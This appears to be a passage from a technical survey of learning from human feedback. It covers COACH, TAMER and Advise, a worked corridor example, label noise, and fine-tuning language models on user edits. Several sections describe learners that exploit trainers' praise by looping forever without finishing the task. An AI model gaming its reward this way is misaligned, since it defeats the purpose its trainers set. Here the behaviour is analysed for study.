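MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of the researchers trained it with a Wii controller that sent feedback of −1, +1 or +4. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball, hiding from it, and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder.

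To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed the +4 button. That button used an eligibility trace with λ = 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% as much credit as the latest one. The ordinary buttons used λ = 0.95, which halves the credit about every half second. The trainer could control how far back the feedback reached by choosing which button to press.

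TAMER learned the three simplest behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rapid reward presses, which the system added up into one large reward. The trainer then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward.

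For example, suppose TAMER predicts a response of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. If the trainer presses +1 for staying, the prediction for staying falls because 1 is less than 5, and enough of these presses bring it below the 3 predicted for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

The comparison favours COACH because the trainer co-wrote the paper and used the training strategies that COACH supports. A trainer who always rewarded a good action equally would not have caused this kind of forgetting in TAMER, but the dog experiment suggests that few people train that way. Zhang and colleagues report that in simulated tests, too, the algorithms' convergence depended critically on how well the feedback matched the kind they were designed for.

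Later versions used neural networks. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people each spend 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. The agent learned from screen images, and the system stored every press so that it could reuse it in training. All nine agents scored at least as high as their trainers, and six scored higher. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) used Deep COACH to teach two navigation tasks in Minecraft. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 presses, though the trainers were two of the researchers. They gave feedback less often as the behaviour improved. GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE later replaced occasional presses with continuous scores.

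### When COACH converges to the wrong policy

COACH's guarantee depends on the trainer giving advantages. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered three things that a trainer might supply:

- *reward feedback*, which gives the immediate reward for the latest step
- *policy feedback*, which gives 1 if the action matches the policy she has in mind and 0 if it doesn't
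- *advantage feedback*, which compares the action with what the learner usually does.

COACH does not use the task's discount factor, so it can overvalue distant rewards. In Shah and colleagues' example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.5, going left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so going right is better. COACH compares the undiscounted totals, 14 and 10, and goes left.

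Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally with reward, policy and advantage feedback. But they argue this only for reward and policy feedback, and they accept that COACH should converge under advantage feedback.

E-COACH, a variant by Shah and colleagues, multiplies each update by the discount factor raised to the number of steps since the run began, and doesn't let the trace decay. Under reward feedback, its updates match on average those of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. The same result holds under advantage feedback, because each later action has an expected advantage of zero, so feedback on later steps adds nothing on average to the credit for earlier ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, but only to a local optimum or a saddle point, which may not be the best policy.

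The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer who responds to every step without delay. The proof for policy feedback also assumes that the approvals can go on forever. If reaching the goal ends the run, a learner that maximises total approval may do better by never reaching it. The shrinking updates also make E-COACH slow to respond when a trainer wants to fix the end of a long task. With a discount factor of 0.9, feedback on the 50th step has about half a percent of the weight of feedback on the first.

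Shah and colleagues also ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH did well under all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly under reward feedback, which contains no judgement about the future, and had some difficulty with advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural research indicating that people rarely give reward feedback, so this weakness may matter little in practice.

### Advise: counting votes for the best action

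*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, which treats each press as the trainer's judgment of whether an action is the best one in its state. The earlier formula follows from Bayes' rule, starting with even odds that the action is right. If the trainer is correct with probability C, each approval multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C) and each disapproval divides them by the same factor, so only the difference between the numbers of approvals and disapprovals matters.

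For the earlier trainer who is right 80% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds by 4. Three more approvals than disapprovals therefore make the odds 4³ = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%, whether she gave three approvals and no disapprovals or thirteen approvals and ten disapprovals.

If only one action in each state can be correct, a disapproval of one action also counts in favour of the others. Suppose going right in cell 4 has three more approvals than disapprovals, and going left has one disapproval. The odds that going right is correct are then 4⁴ = 256 to 1.

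Griffith and colleagues designed Advise to work alongside reinforcement learning on a reward from the task itself. At each step, it multiplies each action's probability under reinforcement learning by its probability based on the trainer's votes, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If reinforcement learning gives going right a 30% chance and the trainer's votes give it 98.5%, the combined policy goes right 96.5% of the time. In states without votes, Advise leaves the reinforcement learning policy unchanged.

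They tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the trainer. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the score of a learner without feedback and 1 is the highest possible score. With correct feedback on every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The best of three rival methods, all of which convert feedback into numerical rewards, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the program labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did best in Frogger, but one rival scored 0.25 in Pac-Man compared with 0.13 for Advise. When the labels were right only 55% of the time, Advise did about as well as the learner without feedback, while another rival fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man.

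Advise had an advantage in these tests because the researchers gave it the true value of C. In practice, an engineer has to estimate C. Underestimating it wastes feedback. If the trainer is right 80% of the time but the engineer assumes 55%, a lead of three approvals yields only 65% confidence. Overestimating C sped up learning in these tests, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can produce a poor policy when feedback is rare, because a single wrong press then has a lot of influence.

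In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who all judged the same recorded games, and set C at 0.7. On one board, the average score over 1,000 games of learning was 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the human teachers. On a second board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong, whereas people could recognise several good ways to play.

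### Demonstrating or judging?

*Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Knox, Taylor and Stone, 2011) reports a pilot study of whether it is better to show a learner what to do or to judge its attempts. Sixteen students in a first computer science course taught Mountain Car and Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced. Each student taught both tasks both ways, by controlling the learner and by pressing reward and punish keys for a TAMER learner, with a practice session before each. The policies learned from demonstration copied the actions taken in the most similar demonstrated states, while the TAMER policies predicted key presses from the most similar judged states.

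On average, demonstration produced better policies in both tasks. But the difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared only the sessions in which students used a method second. Feedback produced much better policies when a student had already taught the task by demonstration. Knox and colleagues suggest that people learn a good strategy more easily by controlling the cart or car themselves, and that giving feedback with buttons takes more getting used to than using controls that resemble a video game's.

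The sample is too small to settle the matter, and Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests for this reason. A simulated coin toss decided the order, and feedback came first for 14 of the 16 students in Cart Pole and for 9 of the 13 who finished Mountain Car. The Cart Pole result for feedback in second place comes from only two people. The researchers also changed the instructions after 11 students, telling the rest to press more often. Feedback results improved after that, but the later students may have been better teachers, because demonstration results also improved and the advice should not have affected those.

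The policies learned from demonstrations generally did worse than the demonstrations themselves, which fits what happened with the racing kart that learned from recorded laps. The policies learned from feedback did at least as well as the learner had done during teaching. A trainer who gives feedback watches the learned policy in action and can respond to its mistakes, whereas the demonstrators in this study never saw what their policy would do without them.

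### What silence means

Trainers often give no feedback. In the Bowling experiment, people pressed a button about once every 25 steps. In Pac-Man, where the game paused after each move to let them respond, they still gave no feedback on 30% of the moves.

TAMER doesn't learn from silence, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and no longer giving feedback. If it treated silence as a score of zero, a satisfied trainer who stopped giving feedback would gradually erase what she had taught. In the table from the corridor example, a prediction of 1 would fall to 0.11 after ten silent visits. COACH doesn't change the policy either when f is zero, but MacGlashan and colleagues interpret zero to mean that the action was about as good as usual. In the 2011 pilot study, students received instructions that silence meant neutral.

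If a lack of feedback has no effect on the policy, learning stops when the trainer stops giving feedback. TAMER's model can still choose actions, but its mistakes in unfamiliar states stay uncorrected. Advise can keep improving only because it also learns from a task reward, which a policy trained on feedback alone doesn't have.

A trainer's silence can be informative if her habits are known. Suppose she scolds 80% of bad actions but praises only 20% of good ones. She then stays silent after 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, so if the two are equally common, an action she doesn't respond to has an 80% chance of being good. Silence from a trainer who praises often and scolds rarely would instead suggest that the action was bad, and silence from someone who isn't watching would mean nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a method, SABL, that learns from the data how often a trainer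 gives explicit praise or punishment.

After the first round of judging, Cederborg and colleagues tried to control what their teachers meant by silence. They told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. The first instruction lowered the scores on the two boards to 447 and 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher. The second left them almost unchanged, at 459 and 410.

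Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the learner interpreted silence. Counting silence as approval worked better than counting it as disapproval, even for teachers who had been told that silence meant disapproval. Teachers may naturally let good moves pass without comment. But the recorded games were much better than random play, so almost any method that favoured the recorded moves would have helped. When the human judgements were replaced with the same label for every move, the learner did significantly better with "good" than with "bad". If the recordings came from a poor player, counting silence as approval could instead teach the learner that player's mistakes.

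## One small task taught four ways, with few labels and with wrong labels

Experiments on karts, Atari games, chat models and virtual dogs differ in too many ways to compare the four routes fairly. The ten-cell corridor is small enough to work out every figure by hand. Here the policy is a table with a separate entry for each of the nine cells where the learner has a choice, so teaching about one cell changes the entry for another only if the method makes it do so.

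### What one label changes

The learner starts by going left or right with equal probability in every cell. Behaviour cloning needs nine corrections to teach the whole policy, one for each cell. If the learner ignores future approval, as TAMER does, an approving press also affects the policy in only one cell.

A comparison changes only cells that appear in the two runs, and it can change one of them the wrong way. Suppose the teacher prefers the straight run of 9 steps to the clumsy run of 11 steps, which turned back in cell 4. Contrastive preference learning adds up log π(a | s) over each run and compares the totals. Nine of the clumsy run's steps also occur in the straight run, so they cancel if we ignore discounting. That leaves the left turn in cell 4 and the second step right from cell 3, and training makes both less likely. Cell 4 moves towards "right" and cell 3 moves towards "left",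 by equal amounts. The teacher didn't object to going right in cell 3, but the clumsy run contains that step twice, so later comparisons have to undo that change. Comparing a clip from cell 4 to cell 6 with one from cell 4 to cell 2 avoids this error, but it still changes only cells 3, 4 and 5.

A learned reward can guide actions in many more cells. With a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier reward of 1 for the step into cell 10 alone determines the whole policy.

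The learner does this by trial and error. If it tosses a coin at every step from cell 1, it needs 90 steps on average to first reach the goal. After that, each run to the goal can carry the reward back at least one more cell, so nine runs are enough if the learner replaces its old estimates with new ones. A simulator can do this instantly, but every run on a physical robot takes time, and Celemin and colleagues count avoiding this search among the main advantages of teaching a robot interactively.

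### Praise that the learner can collect

Now suppose the teacher gives +1 for every step to the right and 0 for every step to the left, and an engineer treats these presses as ordinary reward. All of the presses are correct. But in cell 9, finishing earns 1 and ends the run, while stepping back to cell 8 and forward again, over and over, is worth

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

The policy that collects the most praise therefore walks right to cell 9 and then moves back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever. It chooses correctly in eight of the nine cells but never reaches the goal.

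Punishing steps to the left can remove the loop. If each one costs p, pacing is worth (0.9 − p) / 0.19, which drops below 1 once p is more than 0.71. With rewards of +1 and −0.5, the learner still paces. For a discount factor γ, p has to exceed γ + γ² − 1, which is 0.19 when γ is 0.7 and 0.97 when γ is 0.99. When γ is below about 0.62, the learner finishes without any punishment. The teacher could instead give extra praise at the goal, but the final step would have to earn more than 4.74 when γ is 0.9 and nearly 50 when γ is 0.99.

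Knox and Stone named this the *positive circuits* problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and examined it at greater length in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015). For the 2015 paper, they ran reinforcement learning on models of the feedback that 19 people had given to TAMER learners in Mountain Car, using a range of discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible result: the car never reached the hilltop within the 400-step limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, this happened with 18 of the models. The undiscounted learners often did well at first but got worse with more training. They also collected more predicted praise than learners that ignored the future, even though those learners did the task better.

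Those trainers had taught learners that ignored future praise, so they never had the chance to respond to a car going round in circles. In a second experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot in a 30-cell maze, and the robot used its assigned discount factor throughout. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The groups had only 7 to 10 trainers each, but the difference between a factor of 0 and a factor of 1 was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). Trainers adapted, and most whose robots used 0.99 or 1 punished more than they praised. Even so, 35 of the 42 final reward models contained at least one loop with a net positive reward.

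One reason is that people like to praise. In Knox and Stone's older data from Tetris and Mountain Car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) still warns robot builders about the resulting loops.

People also don't seem to think of praise as something for the learner to accumulate. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 people to respond to single steps by virtual dogs that were supposed to follow a garden path to a house. Thirty-six of them gave responses that would let a dog gain net reward by walking in at least one loop. Yet 35 of the 39 said that a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four helpings of praise over nothing, so they didn't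 think dogs were indifferent to future rewards. Sixteen mostly praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house. In the corridor, +1 for steps in both directions would make pacing back and forth worth 10.

Many trainers kept rewarding a dog that was exploiting their praise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained a single dog whose behaviour improved over several simulated days. Their praise for correct steps shrank but stayed positive. On the last day the dog walked a loop through the garden, and 24 of the 37 still gave it more reward than punishment. In the later study, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned. Some dogs took feedback as a sign of whether a step was correct, and people could teach them the whole task. Dogs that instead maximised total reward learned to stay on the path but generally failed to go into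 the house, and their trainers cut back on praise no more than the other trainers did. These dogs could learn the task, since a simulated teacher taught it to them by punishing backward steps and rewarding entry into the house.

An engineer therefore can't count on the teacher to remove the loop. Ignoring future praise removes it, but then each press teaches the table about only one cell. Using only punishment also works in the plain corridor, because finishing ends the punishment. But if there were a pit just beyond cell 1, a learner in cell 1 would jump into it, since that takes one punished step and reaching the goal takes nine. Knox and Stone reject all-negative feedback because using it means assuming that every way of ending the task is a success.

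Knox and Stone's own remedy is to let the task continue. Suppose that reaching cell 10 returns the learner to cell 1, where it can earn more praise. Always going right now earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10. Turning back in cell 9 wastes a step and is worth 9, so looping is no longer the better choice. When they changed the maze in this way and analysed the sessions of 107 trainers, success was about the same for every discount factor below 1.

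Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 also seemed to have learned where the goal was, not just which moves to make. Of the 19 that trainers taught successfully, 18 reached the goal from all ten test cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another, compared with none of the robots with a factor below 0.9. The robots may have explored different amounts during training, which could explain part of the gap. Still, this is evidence that button presses can teach a policy about places where nobody pressed a button.

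The result depended on a robot that could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. A version that concentrated its recalculation on cells near its current position took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the original. Few real tasks are small enough for full recalculation, and Knox and Stone recommended learners that ignore future praise for practical applications.

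### A fifth of the labels are wrong

Suppose 20% of the teacher's corrections are wrong at random, and the table uses the majority correction in each cell. With five corrections per cell, the majority is right in 94% of cells. The chance that it is right in all nine is 0.942⁹, or 58%. One wrong cell is enough to ruin the policy. If most corrections in cell 4 are "left", the learner moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 and never gets past them. The same figures apply to five good-or-bad presses per cell, because with only two actions, "left was wrong" means "go right".

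An engineer may have information that isn't in the table. Suppose she knows that the goal is at one end of the corridor, but not which end. Her reward model then has one unknown parameter, and all 45 corrections are evidence about it. The majority of them indicates the wrong end about once in 300,000 tries. Whenever the majority is right, the learner can work out the correct move in every cell.

| Corrections per cell | Total | All nine cells right, separate majorities | All nine cells right, pooled on one parameter |
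| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 13% | 98% |
| 3 | 27 | 37% | 99.98% |
| 5 | 45 | 58% | 99.9997% |
| 21 | 189 | 99% | practically 100% |

To be 99% sure of the whole policy, the table needs 189 corrections and the one-parameter reward needs 13.

The gain comes from what the engineer knew beforehand. Nine choices between left and right allow 512 policies, and she could rule out all but two of them, all left and all right. A cloned policy restricted to the same two would benefit just as much from pooling. A reward model has the advantage only when the task is easier to describe by its goal than by its moves, as in a maze.

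### Most of the labels share a mistake

Pooling is just as effective at spreading a systematic error. Suppose most of the labellers saw a map printed back to front, so that 60% of all corrections are "left", which is wrong. With separate majorities of five, each cell still has a 32% chance of being correct, and on average about three of the nine are. With 45 pooled votes, the learner has a 91% chance of going the wrong way in every cell, and with 450 votes this is almost certain. The 60/40 split shows that the labels are noisy, but not which side is mistaken.

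The outcome is different if the mistake affects only a few places. If the teacher sees cells 6 and 7 poorly, she might always say "left" there and "right" everywhere else. The table reproduces her labels, so a learner starting from cell 1 gets stuck moving back and forth between cells 5 and 6. Pooling gives 35 votes to 10 for the right-hand end, which corrects both cells.

But perhaps she had a good reason. If cell 7 contained a hazard, her ten exceptional labels would be the most valuable ones in the set, and pooling would discard them. A reward with one parameter cannot represent "the goal is on the right, but keep out of cell 7". The engineer has to ask the teacher which explanation is true, because the labels are identical in both cases.

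### Unequal labels, more actions and shared networks

The figure of one in 300,000 assumes that every label is equally informative about the reward, but comparisons often aren't. If the teacher judges two-step clips only by whether they reach cell 10, any pair in which neither clip reaches it is a tie. If only five of 45 comparisons show one clip that reaches the goal and one that doesn't, the pooled answer depends on those five labels and is right 94% of the time, compared with 58% in the table.

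The corridor also has only two actions, which makes a correction and a press look equally useful. Information is measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With two equally likely actions, a correction and a good-or-bad press each carry at most 1 bit. With ten, a correction carries up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a press still carries at most 1 and usually less. If the learner picks one of the ten actions at random, nine presses in ten will be disapprovals, and the average press carries 0.47 bits. Finding the right action by trying them one at a time takes 5.4 presses on average, but only one accurate correction is needed.

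Random errors widen the gap between corrections and presses. When 20% of labels are wrong, a correction among ten actions still carries up to 2.0 bits, but a press carries at most 0.28. Wrong corrections are spread over nine actions and seldom agree, so the right action usually gets the most votes. Five corrections per cell now pick it 98.6% of the time, and all nine cells are right 88% of the time instead of 58%. This benefit disappears if the teacher's errors always favour the same wrong action. The 3.3-bit maximum assumes a teacher who knows the right action.

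Most real policies are networks, which fall between a table and a single parameter because their cells share some of what they learn. As a rough model, suppose the nine cells form three groups of three, and each group learns one move from its 15 corrections. With 20% random errors, all nine cells are then right 98.7% of the time, which is most of the benefit of full pooling. The drawback is that corrections for two cells can outnumber those for a third that needs a different move. If the right move in cell 5 were to go left through a side door, a network that represented cell 5 much like cells 4 and 6 could learn to go past the door, even if every label were correct.

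## Edits to a writing assistant's drafts, used as examples, comparisons and costs

A correction in the corridor specifies a single move, whereas someone who edits a draft email corrects a whole text. She needs the email anyway, so the developer gets her edit without paying for it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a language model on logs of such edits. Each record contains a prompt x, the assistant's draft y and the user's edited version y′. A developer can use each record as an example to imitate, a comparison or a cost.

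### One record, three objectives

Suppose the assistant drafts "I am writing to let you know that the report will be late" and the user changes this to "Sorry, the report will be late".

Imitation treats the edited text as the right answer. This is behaviour cloning, and training maximises

Σ log π(y′ | x)

The draft plays no part in it.

The comparison uses the DPO loss, with the edit y′ as the preferred text and the draft y as the rejected one. This makes sense when the user improved the draft but left other faults in it, because the edit can be better than the draft without being worth copying.

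The cost is the amount of editing. Turning the draft into the edit takes eight word changes (one replacement and seven deletions), which is 0.62 per word of the 13-word draft. A network f learns to predict the cost c of a draft by minimising

Σ (f(x, y) − c)²

Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that minimises the average of

f(x, y) + β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

where ρ is the model that wrote the drafts. The user's edit becomes a grade, and her wording is lost.

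The three methods also treat unedited drafts differently. Imitation trains the policy to reproduce them, and the cost model records a cost of zero, the best possible score. DPO learns nothing from them because the draft and the final text are identical. In all three methods, a draft left unedited by a satisfied user looks the same as one left unedited by a user in a hurry.

### What the analysis assumes about users

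Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user turns draft y into y′, and π* for the ideal policy, which minimises the expected editing cost plus the KL penalty. Misra and colleagues assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Suppose the ideal policy writes a short email nine times as often as a long one. The condition is then that users who see the long email change it to the short one nine times as often as users who see the short email make the reverse change. If this holds, the recorded edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, with lower expected cost in place of higher reward, which justifies using DPO.

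They also assume that, for any draft, the user produces the single best text with probability at least γ. The higher γ is, the more often the user fixes everything rather than making a partial correction.

The first condition is strict. A person who always shortens the long version of an email and never lengthens the short one violates it if the ideal policy sometimes writes the long version. Misra and colleagues construct a user who satisfies both conditions, but she ignores the draft, while real editors keep much of it. She writes the best text with some fixed probability and otherwise picks at random from all possible texts.

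### What each route depends on

With unlimited data, imitation learns to write what users produce after one round of editing, which may still be far from ideal. Let D be the distance between the starting model and the ideal policy, measured as the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. One round of editing reduces this distance to at most (1 − γ)D. If D is 0.8, the remaining distance is at most 0.08 when γ is 0.9, but it can be as large as 0.72 when γ is 0.1, and more records of the same kind don't reduce it.

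If the assistant repeatedly trains on the edits, writes new drafts and collects new edits, each round multiplies the bound by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.1, the bound falls from 0.8 to below 0.08 after 22 rounds. This procedure resembles DAgger, except that the policy trains only on the latest round's edits, because earlier edits are further from the ideal.

For DPO, the bound depends on *coverage*, or how well the recorded pairs of texts test the other policies that training might choose. A policy can rank the recorded pairs almost correctly and still be badly wrong about texts that nobody drafted or edited. Coverage is the largest possible ratio of the second error to the first. In the full proof, the number of records needed grows with the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 3 requires nine times as many records as a ratio of 1.

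Because this bound doesn't contain γ, Misra and colleagues conclude that DPO is more robust to partial edits. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because one step assumes that the recorded edits come from the ideal policy, whatever the draft. If that were true, imitation would work perfectly too. Defining coverage by the pairs users actually produce would repair the step. But small edits produce pairs of similar texts, which may cover other policies poorly, so partial editing could still harm DPO by worsening the coverage figure.

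Learning from edit costs requires no assumption about how users choose their edits. It works well if the cost function is simple, for example if the amount of editing depends on a few features of the draft. The logged drafts must also include the kinds of text that the ideal policy would write. If the ideal policy always writes one text, and the starting model writes it 1% of the time, the part of the bound that comes from learning the cost grows by a factor of 100. The analysis uses a pessimistic cost estimate, the highest cost consistent with the records, so that the policy can't exploit drafts on which there is little data. Misra and colleagues consider this estimate impractical to compute in general.

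A partial correction also distorts the cost. A user who fixes only one of five faults makes few changes, so a poor draft scores nearly as well as one that needed little work.

### The experiment with strong and weak users

The test tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), in which an assistant infers a written description of the user's taste and adds it to later prompts, without any fine-tuning. The assistant summarises articles or turns notes into emails. The user has hidden preferences that depend on the source of the text, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" for one source and a question-and-answer format for another. The assistant isn't told the source, so it has to work out from the text which preferences apply.

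Misra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, as the user. They logged 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, once with a "strong" user who edited for every preference and once with a "weak" user who edited for only some of them each time. The same ideal text would satisfy both users. They then tested every policy, including those trained on the weak user's edits, on 200 new documents with the strong user.

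The table gives the average number of word changes per word of draft, over three runs. Lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
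| Choosing a policy during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitation cut editing by over 40% when it learned from complete corrections and by almost nothing when it learned from partial ones, as the theory predicts. For emails, the difference was small.

The evidence that DPO works better with partial edits is weaker. Its lead over imitation on summaries (0.83 to 0.93) is smaller than the spread of 0.19 in the imitation result. When Misra and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, the lead disappeared (0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for imitation). Imitation again did worse with the weak user's edits (0.77) than with the strong user's (0.49). On emails, DPO beat imitation in both tests with either user's edits.

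The theory also does not explain why DPO did worse than no training on summaries with the strong user's edits. A cost above 1 is possible only when the edited text is longer than the draft, so some of DPO's summaries must have been much too short for the user. Policies trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off every method's output after 200 characters of repetition, so the figures are for trimmed texts.

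Likelihood displacement may have contributed, since it is worst when the model represents the two texts similarly, and a draft and its edit often share most of their words. Misra and colleagues didn't test this. They chose each method's settings by how much probability the trained model gave to held-out edits, which suits imitation better than DPO.

The cost route was difficult to implement, so they did not run it, and the experiment compares only two of the three objectives. No real person edited any of the drafts.

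### Combining the losses, or choosing later

The simplest combination adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss. For summaries, this gave by far the best results, with costs of 0.21 and 0.36, plausibly because imitation keeps the edited text probable while DPO pushes the policy away from the faults in the draft. But for emails with the weak user's edits, the combination was no better than the untrained model. The right weight on the imitation loss depends on the data, and Misra and colleagues suspect that their method did not always find it.

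Even the best policy for summaries sometimes applied a preference it had learned to the wrong documents. For example, it wrote questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and ordinary prose for a user who wanted questions and answers.

The other approach trains several policies and chooses among them while people use the assistant. Misra and colleagues used a standard *bandit* algorithm, a method for dividing trials among options whose quality is unknown. Before each draft, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

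average cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the number of the current round and N is how often it has used that policy. The second term favours policies that it has tried less. With α set to 150, as in the experiment, suppose that at round 100 one policy has averaged 60 word changes over 80 drafts and another has averaged 90 over 20. Their scores are 60 − 36 = 24 and 90 − 72 = 18, so the algorithm tries the second policy again, despite its worse record.

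The algorithm uses the cost of editing to choose among policies trained by imitation, DPO and the combined loss, but not to train them. In every column of the table, at least one of these policies did better alone than the algorithm did, because the algorithm writes some of its 200 drafts with the worse ones. But a developer doesn't know the best policy in advance, so Misra and colleagues compared each method's largest shortfall against the best method in any of the four settings. This was 0.87 for DPO, 0.58 for imitation and 0.16 for both the combined loss and the algorithm. They report a slight advantage for the algorithm, but the gap of 0.003 is far smaller than the variation between runs.

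### Edits by real translators and writers

Translators routinely correct machine translations, and their edits give some support for combining the losses. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a language model on 7,000 such records for English to German and 9,290 for English to Russian. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts. An automatic quality measure gave these scores out of 100:

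| Training | German | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Imitation | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Imitation, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |

The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. Training on comparisons did little to fix this, because it can make a good translation more likely than a bad one while both remain unlikely. Imitation taught the model to produce translations. Translators had also left 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged, and those records are useful only for imitation.

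Edits can also go out of date. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used translators' corrections to an older system's drafts. A translator who corrects a clumsy draft keeps much of its wording, so the result can be better than the draft but worse than what a newer model writes unaided. On English to Hindi, imitating the edits raised the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points. DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between test runs.

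Their own method tends to lower the probability of both the old draft and the edit, but it lowers the draft's more. Penalties protect the new model's own translation and keep its word-by-word probabilities near their starting values. This method raised the share by 14.9 points. An AI model made these judgements, but professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. Accuracy got slightly worse, and nearly all the improvement was in style and fluency, which the researchers had selected the edits for. With unselected edits to English-to-Turkish translations, the gain was 4.6 points.

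In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of answers and asked them to mark the passages they liked and disliked, say why, and choose the better answer. The model then rewrote the disliked passages itself. Training the model to imitate the rewrites barely changed its rating from human judges, which went from 1383 to 1377 on the Elo scale used in chess. Further training on comparisons between each draft and its full rewrite raised the rating to 1612, while training on comparisons between two ordinary drafts raised it to 1465. The data covered only 277 responses, so the ratings are uncertain. Here too, DPO sometimes failed on pairs that differed by a single edit, and the researchers got better results with a loss that favours lowering the probabilities of both versions.

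Edits can also train a reward model, a use that Misra and colleagues don't consider. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained one on professional writers' edits to 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, together with quality scores from before and after editing. They used it to pick the best of several machine revisions. Experienced writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores differed by more than one point out of ten.

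### When the editor knows more than the model

An edit can be correct and still be a bad example. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined clinicians' edits to 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted from conversations. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result she had seen elsewhere. A model that imitates this edit learns to include test results it hasn't seen.

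To measure the harm, Jeong and colleagues used public hospital records and had GPT-5.5 edit AI-written summaries to match doctors' summaries. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on the edited summaries raised its score for matching the doctors' medical content from 0.25 to 0.38, but lowered its score for factual accuracy from 3.4 to 1.9 out of 5. When the researchers undid the edits that the records didn't support before training, the model still improved on measures of similarity to the doctors' summaries, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked ten cases, and in eight they found the untrained model more faithful to the records than the model trained on all the edits. The model trained only on supported edits was at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine of the ten.

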